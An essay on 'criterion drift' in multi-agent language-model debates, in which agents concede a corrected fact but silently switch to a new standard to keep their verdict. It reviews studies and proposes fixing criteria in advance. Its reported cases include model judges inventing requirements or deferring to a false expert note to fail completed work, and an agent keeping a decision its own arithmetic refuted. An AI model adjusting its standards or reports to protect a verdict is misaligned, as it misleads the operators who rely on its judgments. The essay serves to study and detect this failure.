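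The Supernaturalist narrowed a term and wrote as if it had meant the narrower sense all along, as happens in silent drift. It called its reply a refutation, so it conceded nothing explicitly. However, the disputed claim supported its verdict and was not the rule for reaching it. According to the paper, the narrower claim is the correct one, and the agent would have a chance to adopt it when it revised its position. The Empiricist did something similar under attack. It had defined a meaningful statement about the physical world as one that someone can test. When the Supernaturalist pointed out that nobody can test the definition itself, the Empiricist replied that definitions were exempt. The adjudicator rejected this too, because the original wording made no such exception.

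An argument's success depends heavily on the adjudicator's standard, as the results for the three settings show. The agents began each set of debates with the same beliefs.

| What the adjudicator scored | Debates won by the Empiricist | Debates won by the Supernaturalist | Challenges upheld (%) | Defences upheld (%) | Unresolved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 58.6 | 33.5 | 7.8 |
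| Logic and ethics equally | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 63.7 | 24.5 | 11.8 |
| Ethics only | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 13.5 | 13.3 | 73.2 |

(The wins under ethics alone add up to 11, presumably because of a tie.) The ethical standard was based on duty, and the adjudicator left nearly three-quarters of the agents' disputes unresolved because most of them raised no point of duty. The Supernaturalist went from two wins to nine with the same general arguments. A debater that is losing under one standard could therefore gain a lot by proposing another. The settings show an incentive to change the criterion, but the agents could not act on it in this experiment.

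### The pull of the first verdict

Agents also hold on to answers that nobody assigned them. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose the posts that human commenters disagreed on most. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the paper described as outdated. Both models in a pair chose at the same time from five verdicts, such as that the poster was at fault or that nobody was. If they disagreed, each read the other's explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds.

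The paper gives revision rates as a share of all dilemmas. Many debates ended immediately because the models agreed, so the last column below divides each rate by the share of dilemmas on which the pair initially disagreed.

| Pair | Disagreed at first (%) | Model | Revised its verdict, all dilemmas (%) | Revised its verdict, disputed dilemmas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 33.9 | Claude | 28.2 | 83 |
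| | | GPT | 3.1 | 9 |
| Claude and Gemini | 47.0 | Claude | 34.1 | 73 |
| | | Gemini | 33.3 | 71 |
| Gemini and GPT | 46.4 | Gemini | 41.2 | 89 |
| | | GPT | 0.6 | 1 |

GPT-4.1 almost never changed its verdict, while the other two models usually did. It might have had better reasons for its verdicts, and the revision rates can't rule that out because there were no correct answers to check against. But a second experiment suggests that much of its firmness came from having already answered. When the models spoke in turn and GPT-4.1 followed Claude, the two agreed within the first round on nearly 90% of the dilemmas, compared with 66.1% when they answered at the same time. In a statistical model fitted to all the debates, GPT-4.1 had the strongest tendency to repeat its own previous verdict, which multiplied the odds of that verdict by 8.3, and to follow a verdict another model had just given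 in the same round, which multiplied the odds by 8.7.

Newer models show a related pattern. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* measured the probability that Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling gave to the survey option they had chosen. Qwen's probability was 45.9% when it saw only the question and 93.0% once the conversation included its own answer. Inkling's rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Further debate barely changed these probabilities. The paper attributes the initial increase to the mere act of stating an answer. That seems plausible, although by the second measurement the models had also seen their peer's opening answer, and a peer that agreed would have raised the probability too.

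Neither study is evidence of drift, because neither tracked whether agents that kept their verdict also kept their criterion. Attachment to a first verdict explains why an agent keeps it after a correction, but not why the agent changes its criterion, since it could instead ignore the correction or contradict itself. For drift to occur, the agent must also produce reasons that make the verdict look justified.

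### Reasons that follow the verdict

The best evidence that models do this comes from an experiment on models acting as judges. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide whether another agent had completed a task. The judges could read the full record of the agent's work and use tools to inspect the result. The researchers then repeated the evaluation with an added sentence falsely saying that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The four judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and two open-weight models. Depending on the judge and the set of tasks, the sentence overturned up to 40% of the judge's originally correct verdicts.

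One task called for a text-editing script containing three distinct, non-empty macros (stored sequences of keystrokes). Without the false sentence, the judge confirmed every requirement and scored the work at 100% complete. With it, the judge again confirmed that the script met all the stated criteria, but then speculated about what the expert might have objected to. It decided that two of the macros were too trivial to satisfy the "spirit" of the requirement and lowered the score to 88%, although the task never said the macros must be meaningful.

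Another task was to rearrange some files. In both runs, the judge found that all 21 files had moved to the new folders. In the run where it had read the false sentence, the judge called some of the placements "debatable", marked the requirement for correct categories as unmet and failed the work.

In both cases the judge accepted the facts but adopted a stricter standard that would produce the expected verdict. A judge in a database task kept the criterion and contradicted its own findings instead. It confirmed that all 200 records were in place, noted that the expert had said otherwise, and failed the work in deference to the expert.

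These examples show models changing a criterion to fit a verdict, but they don't show drift in a debate, because the judge's verdict came from someone else, nobody had corrected the judge on a fact, and the comparison is between two separate runs. There is also no rate for this behaviour. Brown and colleagues sort the overturned verdicts by whether the judge reached the right conclusion and then deferred, invented evidence or a requirement, or stopped investigating too early. They count the macros case as an invention and the files case as a deferral, the category that contains most of the Claude judges' errors (67% for Sonnet and 75% for Opus). Changed criteria therefore fall into at least two categories, each of which also contains other errors.

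Some of their other results fit the idea that the verdict comes first. The two Claude judges were slightly more likely to give in when they had investigated for longer, perhaps because they spent the extra effort looking for reasons to agree with the expert, or because difficult tasks take longer and leave more room for doubt. On four of the five sets of tasks, false reports of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false reports of success did, possibly because a judge can always think of another requirement for good work to meet, but has to overlook a stated requirement to pass bad work. When the researchers warned Sonnet that any earlier review might be unreliable and told it to reach its own conclusion, the share of correct verdicts overturned fell from 18% to 5%, so the suggested verdict was causing many of the reversals. However, the warning also prevented the expert's note from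 correcting many mistakes.

Debaters show a milder version, in which they hold a conclusion more firmly than the reasons for it. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, agents read either a peer's argument or neutral filler, then rated how far they still agreed with their own earlier position, including its reasons. After pushback, Qwen's most likely rating fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 comparisons, while the probability of its chosen option hardly changed. Inkling's rating usually didn't change. An agent that holds its reasons less firmly than its conclusion can replace them more easily, but the ratings don't show that any agent did so.

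People do something similar. Friesen, Campbell and Kay (2015), in *The Psychological Advantage of Unfalsifiability*, gave supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage supposed scientific facts that either favoured or contradicted their side. Participants whose side the facts contradicted were more likely to call the issue a matter of moral opinion rather than fact. In another experiment, religious participants who had read threatening facts gave less testable reasons for their beliefs. Moving from factual to moral grounds changes what the verdict depends on, and protects the verdict from future facts as well as those already presented. The experiments compare groups, so they don't show individuals conceding a point and then switching standards. They also don't test whether language models change their reasons from the same motives.

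### Pressure to sound agreeable

An agent may concede a point without changing its position. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, agents under friendly instructions strongly agreed with their peers in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies, depending on the committee, and under hostile instructions in only 9.5% to 19.3%. With no instruction about tone, the range was 64.7% to 92.4%, so agents usually agreed even without being told to be friendly. Yet they ended with the option they started with in more than nine cases out of ten.

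If an agent writes "you're right" mostly out of politeness, the correction may never have affected its verdict. The apparent new criterion would then be an attempt to reconcile the polite remark with an answer the agent never reconsidered. If so, friendlier instructions should lead to more concessions that leave the answer unchanged. The paper breaks down changes of answer by how far the agents agreed, not by tone, so its results can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

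Pressure to agree can also lead agents to give up their verdicts, which leaves them no need to defend those verdicts with a new criterion. Sachdeva and van Nuenen first told their models to prioritize the correct verdict and not to change their minds solely for consensus. When they reran the debates with instructions that gave consensus more weight, GPT-4.1 revised its verdict about five times as often against Claude and eighteen times as often against Gemini. The share of dilemmas that ended in agreement rose less, from 90.6% to 93.8% with Claude and from 82.6% to 92.7% with Gemini, and in some debates the two models swapped verdicts.

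Agreeableness can explain why an agent concedes a point in criterion drift, but not, on its own, why the agent's verdict stays the same. Being assigned a side would explain that, and so would being committed to a first answer. An operator who tells debaters both to defend a position and to concede points graciously gives them a reason to concede and a reason to keep their verdict.

### Questions that leave the standard open

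The Reddit dilemmas came with definitions of the five verdicts but no rule for deciding who was at fault, so the models had to use their own values. Sachdeva and van Nuenen used another model to label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48. GPT-4.1 appealed more often than the others to personal autonomy, boundaries and honest communication. Claude's explanations stressed constructive dialogue and conflict resolution when it debated GPT-4.1, and Gemini's tended to stress empathy.

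The values the models used changed along with their verdicts. After revising a verdict, Claude and Gemini often adopted values about personal liberty that GPT-4.1 had used in the first round and they had not. GPT-4.1 rarely gave way to Claude, but when it did, the value it most often adopted was empathy and understanding. In one dispute, a woman complained that her partner had accepted his daughter's thanks for a meal paid for from their joint account. Claude first sided with her because people should acknowledge whose money they are using. Although the facts had not changed, Claude changed both its standard and its verdict after reading the other model's view, and decided that the couple had miscommunicated and nobody was at fault.

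Criterion drift here means a change of criterion without a change of verdict, so that doesn't count. The study also gives little evidence of whether drift occurred in the debates that ended in deadlock. The overlap between the two models' values grew by 30% to 60% in debates that went from disagreement to consensus, but by only 6% to 17% in debates where the models never agreed. The smaller increase is only weak evidence that models that keep their verdicts also keep their values, because the figure compares each model with its opponent and not with its own earlier messages. If a model swapped one value for another and its opponent held neither, the overlap could stay the same. The study counts adopted values only after a change of verdict, so that count would miss the swap too.

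Even a survey question with fixed options can leave open the standard for choosing among them. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, GPT-5.6 Terra was asked whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. It chose "not a moral issue" because it took the question to be about sexual orientation as a trait. Inkling argued that people ordinarily understand the question to cover relationships and gay people's place in society. Terra accepted this reading and changed its answer to "morally acceptable". It could instead have defended its first answer by insisting that the wording referred only to orientation, and nothing in the question would have ruled that out.

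Brown and colleagues' study of judges supports this. The judges made things up most often when deciding whether a task had succeeded, which they could check directly. On more subjective questions they mostly deferred, and the researchers suggest that a judge can rationalise such a verdict without making anything up. By the same reasoning, a debater with a vague question has little need to deny a fact to keep its answer.

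An open question also makes the change harder to object to. The team in the library example had a rule about the median, so B could point out that A had departed from it. If the team had asked only whether the library was fast enough, B would have had to show that A itself had been arguing from the median until it lost the argument about it.

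## Why an unannounced change passes the usual checks

Suppose three agents debate the library for three rounds, and the team's rule is to adopt it if its median response time is at most 200 ms. In round one, all three claim that the median is 240 ms and vote to reject. The team then gives them a new benchmark showing a median of 180 ms, so the right verdict under the rule is now "adopt". All three accept this figure in round two, but they vote to reject in rounds two and three because the slowest 1% of requests take 900 ms. None of them mentions that their reason has changed.

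In a contrasting debate, the benchmark shows 210 ms. The agents accept that figure too and still reject the library, but this time the team's own rule supports rejecting it. A check that can detect criterion drift should give different results for the two debates.

| Check | Benchmark shows 180 ms, agents change the rule | Benchmark shows 210 ms, agents keep the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Reject, 3 to 0 | Reject, 3 to 0 |
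| Consensus | 100% in every round | 100% in every round |
| Changed answers | 0 | 0 |
| Correct factual claims | None in round one, all in round three | None in round one, all in round three |
| Judge's score for argument quality | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge |
| Final accuracy, if the team has an answer key | 0% | 100% |

Both debates are invented, so the table shows what each check counts, not how often it fails in practice.

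Majority vote and consensus use only the verdicts, which are the same in both debates. A consensus rule can also end a debate too early. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), agents debate until they agree, for at most five rounds. Under that rule, the three agents would have stopped after round one and never received the benchmark.

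Counting changed answers can favour the drifting agent. An agent that accepted the 180 ms and correctly switched to "adopt" would add one to the count, while an agent that changed its rule but kept its answer would add nothing. Anyone who treats a changed answer as a sign of conformity would rate the second agent as steadier.

The agents' only factual claim in round one is false and both of their figures in round three are true, so their fact-checking score rises from 0% to 100% as they abandon the team's rule. A fact-checker can confirm that the slowest requests take 900 ms, but it can't mark "900 ms is too slow" as false unless someone has set a limit for those requests.

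Final accuracy does distinguish the two debates, but it requires an answer key, which many debated questions lack. It also doesn't show why agents reached a wrong answer, since agents that ignored the benchmark and kept claiming 240 ms would score the same 0%. And it would miss drift that happens to protect a correct answer. For example, if the true median is 180 ms and an agent arguing for adoption accepts a mistaken figure of 210 ms, it could change its rule to keep its verdict and score 100%.

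### A contradiction against a fixed limit

Agents sometimes accept a new fact but keep both the rule and the verdict, which leaves a plain contradiction. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on travel problems in simulated cities where traffic and opening hours change while the agent works. In one problem, Claude Opus 5 had to decide whether a traveller in Cape Town could drive to a shop, hold a 20-minute meeting there and drive on to another shop, all within 56 minutes. It first estimated 18 + 20 + 12 = 50 minutes and answered that the trip was feasible.

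The agent then found a traffic alert that added 12 minutes to the first drive. It recalculated the total as 62 minutes and wrote that the traveller couldn't make the trip within the limit, but in the same submission it left its decision field at "feasible: true". Zhou and colleagues call this "decision inertia", which they define as keeping a decision despite recognising that a change in the world has invalidated it.

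Spotting this mistake requires no knowledge of Cape Town. The limit is still 56 minutes and the agent's own total is 62, so a short program could check the answer against those two numbers.

In a hypothetical version of this explanation, the agent says that the 56-minute limit applies only to driving. The two drives take 30 + 12 = 42 minutes, so "feasible" follows, and the explanation agrees with the decision. The changed criterion removes the contradiction that would have exposed the error, and a reader would have to go back to the request to discover that the limit included the meeting. The benchmark would mark both versions wrong because it has a reference answer, but an operator without one would have only the explanation to go by.

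Decision inertia is one of several ways agents failed to act on what they had learned. Depending on the setting, agents reported the changes correctly but still reached a wrong decision in 36.4% to 38.6% of the runs where they had observed every relevant change. Those figures also include agents that made a new plan but broke a different constraint. The agents worked alone, with no opponent to concede anything to, so the study doesn't measure drift, but it is evidence that agents often fail to reach the right decision after accepting a fact.

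### Why a new standard can sound like a reply

A judge who scores the quality of arguments reads the agents' reasons, so the judge is more likely to notice a changed rule than a program that counts votes. The judge might still miss the change, and an idea from the philosophy of language may explain why.

In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), David Lewis compared a conversation to a baseball game. The score of a conversation at any point is the set of things the speakers take for granted, including the standards they are using. Unlike a baseball score, it tends to adjust to what people say, which Lewis called accommodation. Ball (2018), in *Lewisian Scorekeeping and the Future*, describes accommodation, to a first approximation, as the tendency of such standards to take whatever values make our utterances true.

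"France is hexagonal" is one of Lewis's examples. In casual talk it passes as true, because a rough description is enough. If someone objects that the coastline is too irregular, the listeners usually switch to a stricter standard of precision, and by that standard the objector is right. Lewis observed that standards rise more easily than they fall. That would help a debater who resists a proposal by demanding more than the original rule required.

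Accommodation might work like this when an agent writes, "You're right, the median is 180 ms. The library is still too slow, since the slowest 1% of requests take 900 ms." The second sentence makes sense only if "too slow" covers the slowest requests, so a cooperative reader takes it that way, and the agent never has to propose the new standard.

The concession makes the change harder to notice. If the agent had answered the benchmark with only "The library is too slow, since the slowest 1% of requests take 900 ms", a reader would probably notice that it had said nothing about the median. When the agent says "You're right" first, it addresses the objection, and its next sentence appears to deal with the rest of the dispute. A judge who rewards agents for responding to each other and citing accurate evidence has good reason to give the message a high score.

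Lewis also pointed out that the need to make a statement acceptable doesn't determine exactly how the standard changes. In his example, a master tells a slave what is permissible, and what counts as permissible shifts to make the master's statement true, but more than one shift would do that. Similarly, a reader can accept that 900 ms is too slow without knowing the new limit. Unlike the master, a debater doesn't have the power to make the rules.

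Accommodation usually depends on nobody objecting. One agent could stop it by replying that the team's rule is about the median, but in this debate all three agents have made the same switch.

Lewis was writing about people, so applying his account to model judges is an inference. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, model judges did adopt stricter standards to fit an expert's supposed verdict, but the experiment tested deference to an authority. Pitre and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, warn more generally that model judges' scores are sensitive to the wording of the prompt and to superficial features of the text. When they asked people which of two debates showed better deliberation, a model judge's scores favoured the same debate in only 56% to 63% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

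### Facts that disappear from the discussion

A reader who wants to catch the change needs to know that the agents accepted a median of 180 ms. That figure may not stay in the discussion for long. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, measured how many of the facts behind a question survive a debate, using this procedure:

1. GPT-5 splits the background of each case into atomic facts, which are short statements that someone can check separately. It marks a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how people understand or judge the case.
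2. Each agent receives some of the facts and a starting answer of yes or no.
3. The agents discuss the case for three rounds.
4. After each round, a model judge lists the facts that each agent's message still contains.

The ethical cases were 710 disputed Reddit posts like those Sachdeva and van Nuenen used. When GPT-4.1 played every agent and all the agents could read each other's messages, the share of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned fell from 1.00 before the debate to 0.790 after round one, 0.601 after round two and 0.465 after round three.

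Newer models did better on the same cases. Gemini 3 retained 76.7% of the critical facts and Qwen 3.5 retained 78.3%. The discussion seems to cause much of the loss. On a separate set of news stories, GPT-4.1 lost 67.8% of the critical facts over three rounds of debate, but only 19.2% over three rounds without contact between the agents.

Wan and colleagues also report how well each agent retained its own facts. GPT-4.1's score fell from 0.964 to 0.183, which probably exaggerates the loss. The score is the number of facts that appear in both the agent's original set and its latest message, divided by the number that appear in either. An agent that kept all four of its own facts and added four from its peers would score 4/8, or 0.5, without having lost anything. The group figures are less affected, because a fact borrowed from a peer was already in the group's original set.

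Some of the loss is harmless, since any summary leaves things out, and Wan and colleagues leave the task of telling useful compression from harmful loss to future work. But GPT-5 judged that in 64.5% of the ethical cases, the facts still present anywhere in the group after round three would support a misleading account.

The same thing could happen with the library. Suppose that by round three the agents write only, "The library is too slow for production, since the slowest 1% of requests take 900 ms." Someone who reads just the final messages sees a true statement and a unanimous verdict. If those messages still included the 180 ms figure, the reader might ask why the agents had rejected a library that was under the limit.

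The study did not record concessions, so it is unknown whether agents drop conceded facts sooner than other facts. It found that the surviving facts were more abstract than the lost ones, averaging 2.73 versus 2.33 on a five-point scale. If this also holds in technical debates, agents should keep the general claim that the library is slow longer than the figure of 180 ms.

Wan and colleagues' method would only partly detect a changed criterion. A researcher could add the team's rule to the list of facts and find out when the agents stopped mentioning it, but not what they replaced it with. If the agents kept quoting the rule but changed the meaning of one of its words, the record would show perfect retention.

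### Measures of the debate process

Pitre and colleagues argue that outcomes such as consensus can hide a poor debate, so they score the process as well. They represent each agent's stance as a number from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A model judge also gives each message a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of its reasoning. For A agents and T rounds, they define engagement as

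Engagement = [1 / (A(T − 1))] × Σ q(a,t) × |x(a,t) − x(a,t−1)|

where x(a,t) is the stance of agent a in round t, q(a,t) is the quality of its reasoning, and the sum covers every agent in every round after the first. An agent earns engagement by changing its stance and giving good reasons for the change.

The formula gives zero for the library case. All three agents strongly disagree with adoption throughout, so every stance change is 0. The judge who scores reasoning can read the earlier turns and might notice the new rule and lower q, but q is multiplied by 0, so this has no effect. Responsiveness, which counts well-reasoned moves towards the rest of the group, is also zero. Balance, which measures whether a group converges gradually, without sudden collapses or reversals, is a perfect 1 because the agents never disagreed with each other.

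Pitre and colleagues interpret low engagement as a sign of stagnation, so a score of zero is a kind of warning. But the debate with the 210 ms benchmark would also score zero, although its agents had no reason to change their positions. A drifting agent could raise the score by softening its position slightly. If one agent moved from −2 to −1 while introducing the new rule, and the judge gave its reasoning 0.9, engagement would be 0.9/6, or 0.15.

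The formulas for these measures contain no term for the criterion. They were designed for other failures, such as one agent dominating the rest, and seem useful for those. The combined process scores matched people's preferences between debates in 70% to 75% of comparisons, against 51% to 57% for consensus. This comparison somewhat favours the process scores, because people were instructed to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence.

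Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, come closer by comparing agents' reasons as well as their verdicts. In their content moderation study, five copies of a model independently decide whether to keep or remove a post. Each copy has a different perspective, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. A program turns each agent's written reasons into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, then calculates how similar the lists are. The reasons count as similar if the average similarity is at least 0.72, and the verdicts count as the same if at least four of the five agents agree.

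This sorts posts into four groups. The table's default actions come from a companion paper, *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026), and the figures come from a test of 1,000 posts that human annotators had also rated.

| Agents' reasons | Agents' verdicts | Posts | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Same | 41 | 0.59 | Accept the verdict |
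| Different | Same | 197 | 0.34 | Accept the verdict and keep the different explanations |
| Different | Different | 635 | 0.73 | Look for more context |
| Similar | Different | 127 | 0.81 | Send the post to a person |

The library debate would fall into the first row, because the agents all reject the library over the slowest requests, and the system would accept their verdict. If one agent had switched to the slowest requests, another to the licence and the third to memory use, the debate would fall into the second row. The system would accept that verdict too, although the saved explanations would let someone discover later that the agents had used three different standards. *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, an earlier version of the work by Wawer and Chudziak, also settles both kinds of agreement automatically and sends only disagreements to a person.

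In moderation, it is sensible to trust agents that agree for different reasons, because they judge each post once and independently, and human annotators disagreed least about the posts on which agents agreed this way. After a concession in a debate, however, agents that agree for different reasons may each have found their own way to keep their verdict.

The program compares agents with each other, but someone could adapt it to compare each agent's reasons before and after a correction. An unchanged verdict with very different reasons would merit a closer look. But the similarity of two texts is a poor guide to whether their criteria match. "The battery must last 8 hours" and "the battery must last 10 hours" are almost the same sentence but set different thresholds, while two pieces of evidence for the same rule may share almost no words. Wawer and Chudziak call this kind of similarity "a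 coarse proxy for reasoning equivalence".

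## Fixing the criterion before the debate, and amending it openly

If an agent changes its criterion after a correction, it can keep its verdict without contradicting itself. Writing the criterion down before the debate exposes the contradiction. Suppose the written limit is 200 ms. If agent A agrees that the median is 180 ms but still answers "reject", its verdict conflicts with that limit, and a short program can catch the conflict.

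A can still bring up the slowest requests. But if the criterion was fixed before the debate, doing so counts as a proposal to change it, and someone other than A decides whether to accept the change.

### Writing the pin

A pin must specify in advance anything an agent might otherwise decide later in its own favour. The table shows a full pin for the library, and its details about the benchmark are invented.

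| Part | What the pin says | A change it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Adopt the library for the team's web service, or reject it | Answering a different question, such as whether the library is well designed |
| Quantity | Median response time in milliseconds, from sending a request to receiving the whole reply | Switching to the slowest 1%, or redefining "response time" |
| Source | The team's own benchmark of 10,000 requests, run on the version under review | Quoting a less favourable benchmark from elsewhere |
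| Threshold | At most 200 ms means adopt, and more means reject | Lowering the limit to 150 ms |
| Weights or priority | None, because only the median counts towards the verdict | Treating the licence or memory use as decisive |
| Scope | Normal daytime traffic, with no comparison to other libraries | Testing at holiday traffic levels, or against a faster rival |
| Burden of proof | One complete run is enough, and anyone who disputes it must name a fault in it | Asking for a second run because the first went the wrong way |
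| Ties and gaps | Average any valid runs that fall on both sides of the limit. Without a valid run, reject | Choosing the convenient run, or the convenient default |

These entries cover all six kinds of change described earlier. The one on weights matters most here. If the pin required only that the median be at most 200 ms, A could reply that a good median is necessary but not sufficient. "Only the median counts" rules out that reply. An operator who has nothing to enter under a heading should write "none", since an agent can fill a blank with anything.

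The operator also has to keep the text in front of the agents:

1. Write the pin before the benchmark results arrive and before assigning anyone a side.
2. Ask each agent to restate the rule in its own words and apply it to a made-up case, such as a library with a median of 190 ms whose slowest 1% of requests take 1,500 ms. The pin's answer is "adopt". An agent that answers "reject" has added a requirement of its own, and the operator finds out before anything depends on it.
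3. Insert the original text, word for word, into every prompt in every round, including the judge's. An agent's paraphrase won't do, because it may already contain a new definition. Stating the rule only at the start won't do either, since some debates show agents just the latest turns.
4. At the verdict, have each agent fill in a short form with the figure it accepts, the pinned limit, whether the figure passes, and the verdict that follows.
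5. Give agents a separate heading for anything else they think the team should know, including proposed amendments.

The prompt should also allow a debater with an assigned side to report that its side has lost under the pinned criterion, and to propose an amendment if it has one. Otherwise, if A must argue for rejection whatever happens, it has nothing coherent to write once the median turns out to be 180 ms.

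*A Structured Debate Protocol*, a short guide to productive disagreement, recommends a similar order. Participants define the claim, explain why it matters to them, agree on what evidence would be enough, and then list what something must do to satisfy the claim. Standards of evidence and criteria are separate steps, like the burden of proof and the threshold in the pin. Asking why the claim matters is also worth copying. If the team writes "visitors should not have to wait for pages" beside the pin, it can test proposed amendments against that reason.

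The guide reports no trial of its method, and no study appears to have tested pinning the criterion on agents that concede a fact but keep their verdict. The evidence for it comes from an experiment with people and from models doing related tasks.

### Choosing a standard before meeting the candidates

Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, studied how people justify favouring one applicant over another. In one of three experiments, participants assessed applicants for police chief, described as male or female and as either streetwise or formally educated. Participants decided that the job called for whichever credentials the man had, rather than claiming that the men and women had different strengths. For a post in women's studies, the same process favoured women.

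When participants had to commit to their hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared. Uhlmann and Cohen took this as evidence that the flexible criteria helped cause the discrimination and were not just an excuse people gave afterwards.

This resembles criterion drift because the participants accepted the facts about each applicant and adjusted the standard for judging those facts. But nobody had corrected them, and the comparison is between groups who saw different applicants, so it doesn't show anyone abandoning a standard they had already used. The idea that language models would respond to a prior commitment in the same way is an inference.

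The timing of the commitment matters for operators as well as agents. Participants chose their criteria before they knew whom the criteria would help. A team that already wants to reject the library and has seen its response times can write a pin that guarantees rejection. The agents would then follow the pin faithfully, but the debate would be worthless.

The hiring result also needs some caution. *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020) describes a replication, with new data, of earlier work on how people rationalise gender discrimination. The paper calls the replication "semi-independent" because Uhlmann, a co-author, was on the original team. It compares the original explanation, motivated discrimination, with three rivals: people assimilate applicants to what they expect of men and women, liberal participants are motivated in their own way, or participants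 are savvy about studies of this kind.

The last two could weaken or reverse the original pattern in a new sample, but that would not be evidence about prior commitment. If participants no longer favour the man, there is no bias for a commitment to remove. Replicating the bias would not confirm that commitment removes it either, because that claim needs its own test. The 2005 result makes fixing the criterion before a debate worth trying, but it doesn't show how much this would reduce drift between agents.

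### Checking requirements one at a time

Some debate prompts already make agents work from a list of requirements. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate whether another model's response contained an error. In one task, the response was a maths problem that had to meet a specification. They compared competitive debates, in which each side tries to persuade a judge, with debates that aim for consensus and with a collaborative format they designed.

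In the collaborative version, each debater still defends an assigned answer but is instructed to look for decisive errors on either side and to adopt valid points. On every turn, it must choose two to four checks that would settle the question, run each against both answers, and report pass or fail. It must also extract and quote two to four "atomic requirements", meaning single conditions such as "the answer must be an integer". A program marks a quotation as verified only if it matches the source exactly.

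The competitive debaters often misread the task's requirements and made overconfident claims, which could mislead the judge. Misreading a requirement is close to redefining a term, which is one way a criterion drifts.

The collaborative debates found errors far more reliably than the competitive ones. Across four pairings of models, with ten runs each, they scored 12 to 37 points higher on a 100-point scale that penalises missed errors more than false alarms. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, both now old models, the collaborative debates scored 83.5, the consensus debates 82.1 and the competitive debates 62.1. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0.

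These results don't show that the requirement checks caused that gain, because the prompts differ in many ways and the collaborative version holds a debate only when the two models' first answers disagree. Giving competitive debate the same filter raised its scores, but they stayed lower than the collaborative version's for every pairing. Chen and colleagues also removed three other parts of their prompt in turn, which were the system for verifying quotations, the statement of confidence, and the request that debaters audit their own arguments. With all three removed, the average score fell by less than a point, and on one of the three tasks the score rose steadily from 79.7 to 82.8. They never removed only the pass-or-fail checks.

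The prompt would need changes to serve as a pin. Each debater can choose its own decisive checks under it, and is asked for new quotations every turn rather than repeated ones. An agent that fails the requirement it quoted in round one is therefore instructed to quote a different one in round two. A pinned debate should require the same check every time.

The prompt also asks the debater for a one-sentence note describing any change in its view, which a reader looking for drift would want. However, the debater writes this note in its private reasoning, and the format for the public argument has no place for it. Including the note in the public argument would be an easy improvement. Verifying quotations confirms only the wording, so A could quote "response time" accurately from the team's rule and then take it to mean the response time of the slowest requests.

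### Does repeating the rule help?

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on repetition in *When Users Change Their Minds*. They study what they call intent drift, in which an agent's answer still reflects instructions that the user has since replaced or withdrawn. This is nearly the reverse of criterion drift, because the user is entitled to change the standard and the agent fails to keep up. But it is still relevant to whether restating requirements keeps an agent to the right ones.

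Zhang and colleagues took tasks that came with an automatic grader and split each task into separate requirements. A simulated user then introduced the requirements over a conversation, replacing some and withdrawing others, until the remaining ones matched the original task, so the researchers knew the correct final list.

In one experiment, Qwen3.5-122B used tools in a simulated environment to handle 100 tasks involving deliveries, shops and travel. Its average score was 0.720 out of 1 when the user restated the final requirements at the end of the conversation, and 0.594 when the user didn't. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.050 to 0.202, so restating them probably helps, but it's unclear how much. The higher average came from meeting more of the requirements, since the agent got full marks on 19% of tasks either way.

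Stating the criterion once, at the start, may be enough for some tasks. In another experiment, with 125 tasks such as coding and database queries, the same model received the final requirements in the first message, followed by neutral messages confirming that nothing had changed. It scored 0.734, close to the 0.778 it scored when it received only the first message. It scored 0.469 in conversations of the same length in which the requirements changed. The exception was school arithmetic, where its score fell from 0.952 to 0.667 even though the requirements stayed the same.

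So a rule can survive a long conversation fairly well if nobody challenges it. Nobody in this experiment argued for a different rule, but the other agents in a debate may do so in every round, which is a good reason to repeat the original.

Repetition doesn't seem to require a complex system. Zhang and colleagues built one that tracks which requirements remain in force and gives the agent an updated list. It raised the average score on the 125 tasks from 0.367 to 0.467. In a separate run, though, a neutral recap with the same budget scored 0.441 and the full system scored 0.428, a difference that could easily be chance. A pin is even simpler, because the operator already has the correct text and only needs to paste it in.

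Neither this study nor the one on error detection tested criterion drift directly, since neither checked whether agents that had conceded a fact then changed the rule and kept their verdict.

### When the pinned rule is wrong

Pinning assumes that the operator knows the right standard before seeing the cases. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) gives a strong reason to doubt this. Shankar and colleagues studied people who were grading language-model outputs in order to build automatic graders. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading helped them work out their criteria. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs they had seen. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift".

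If the same is true of debates, a fixed criterion can preserve a bad standard and make every agent apply it. In the library example, a criterion that couldn't be amended would require the team to keep using the median, no matter how many page loads the slowest requests delayed.

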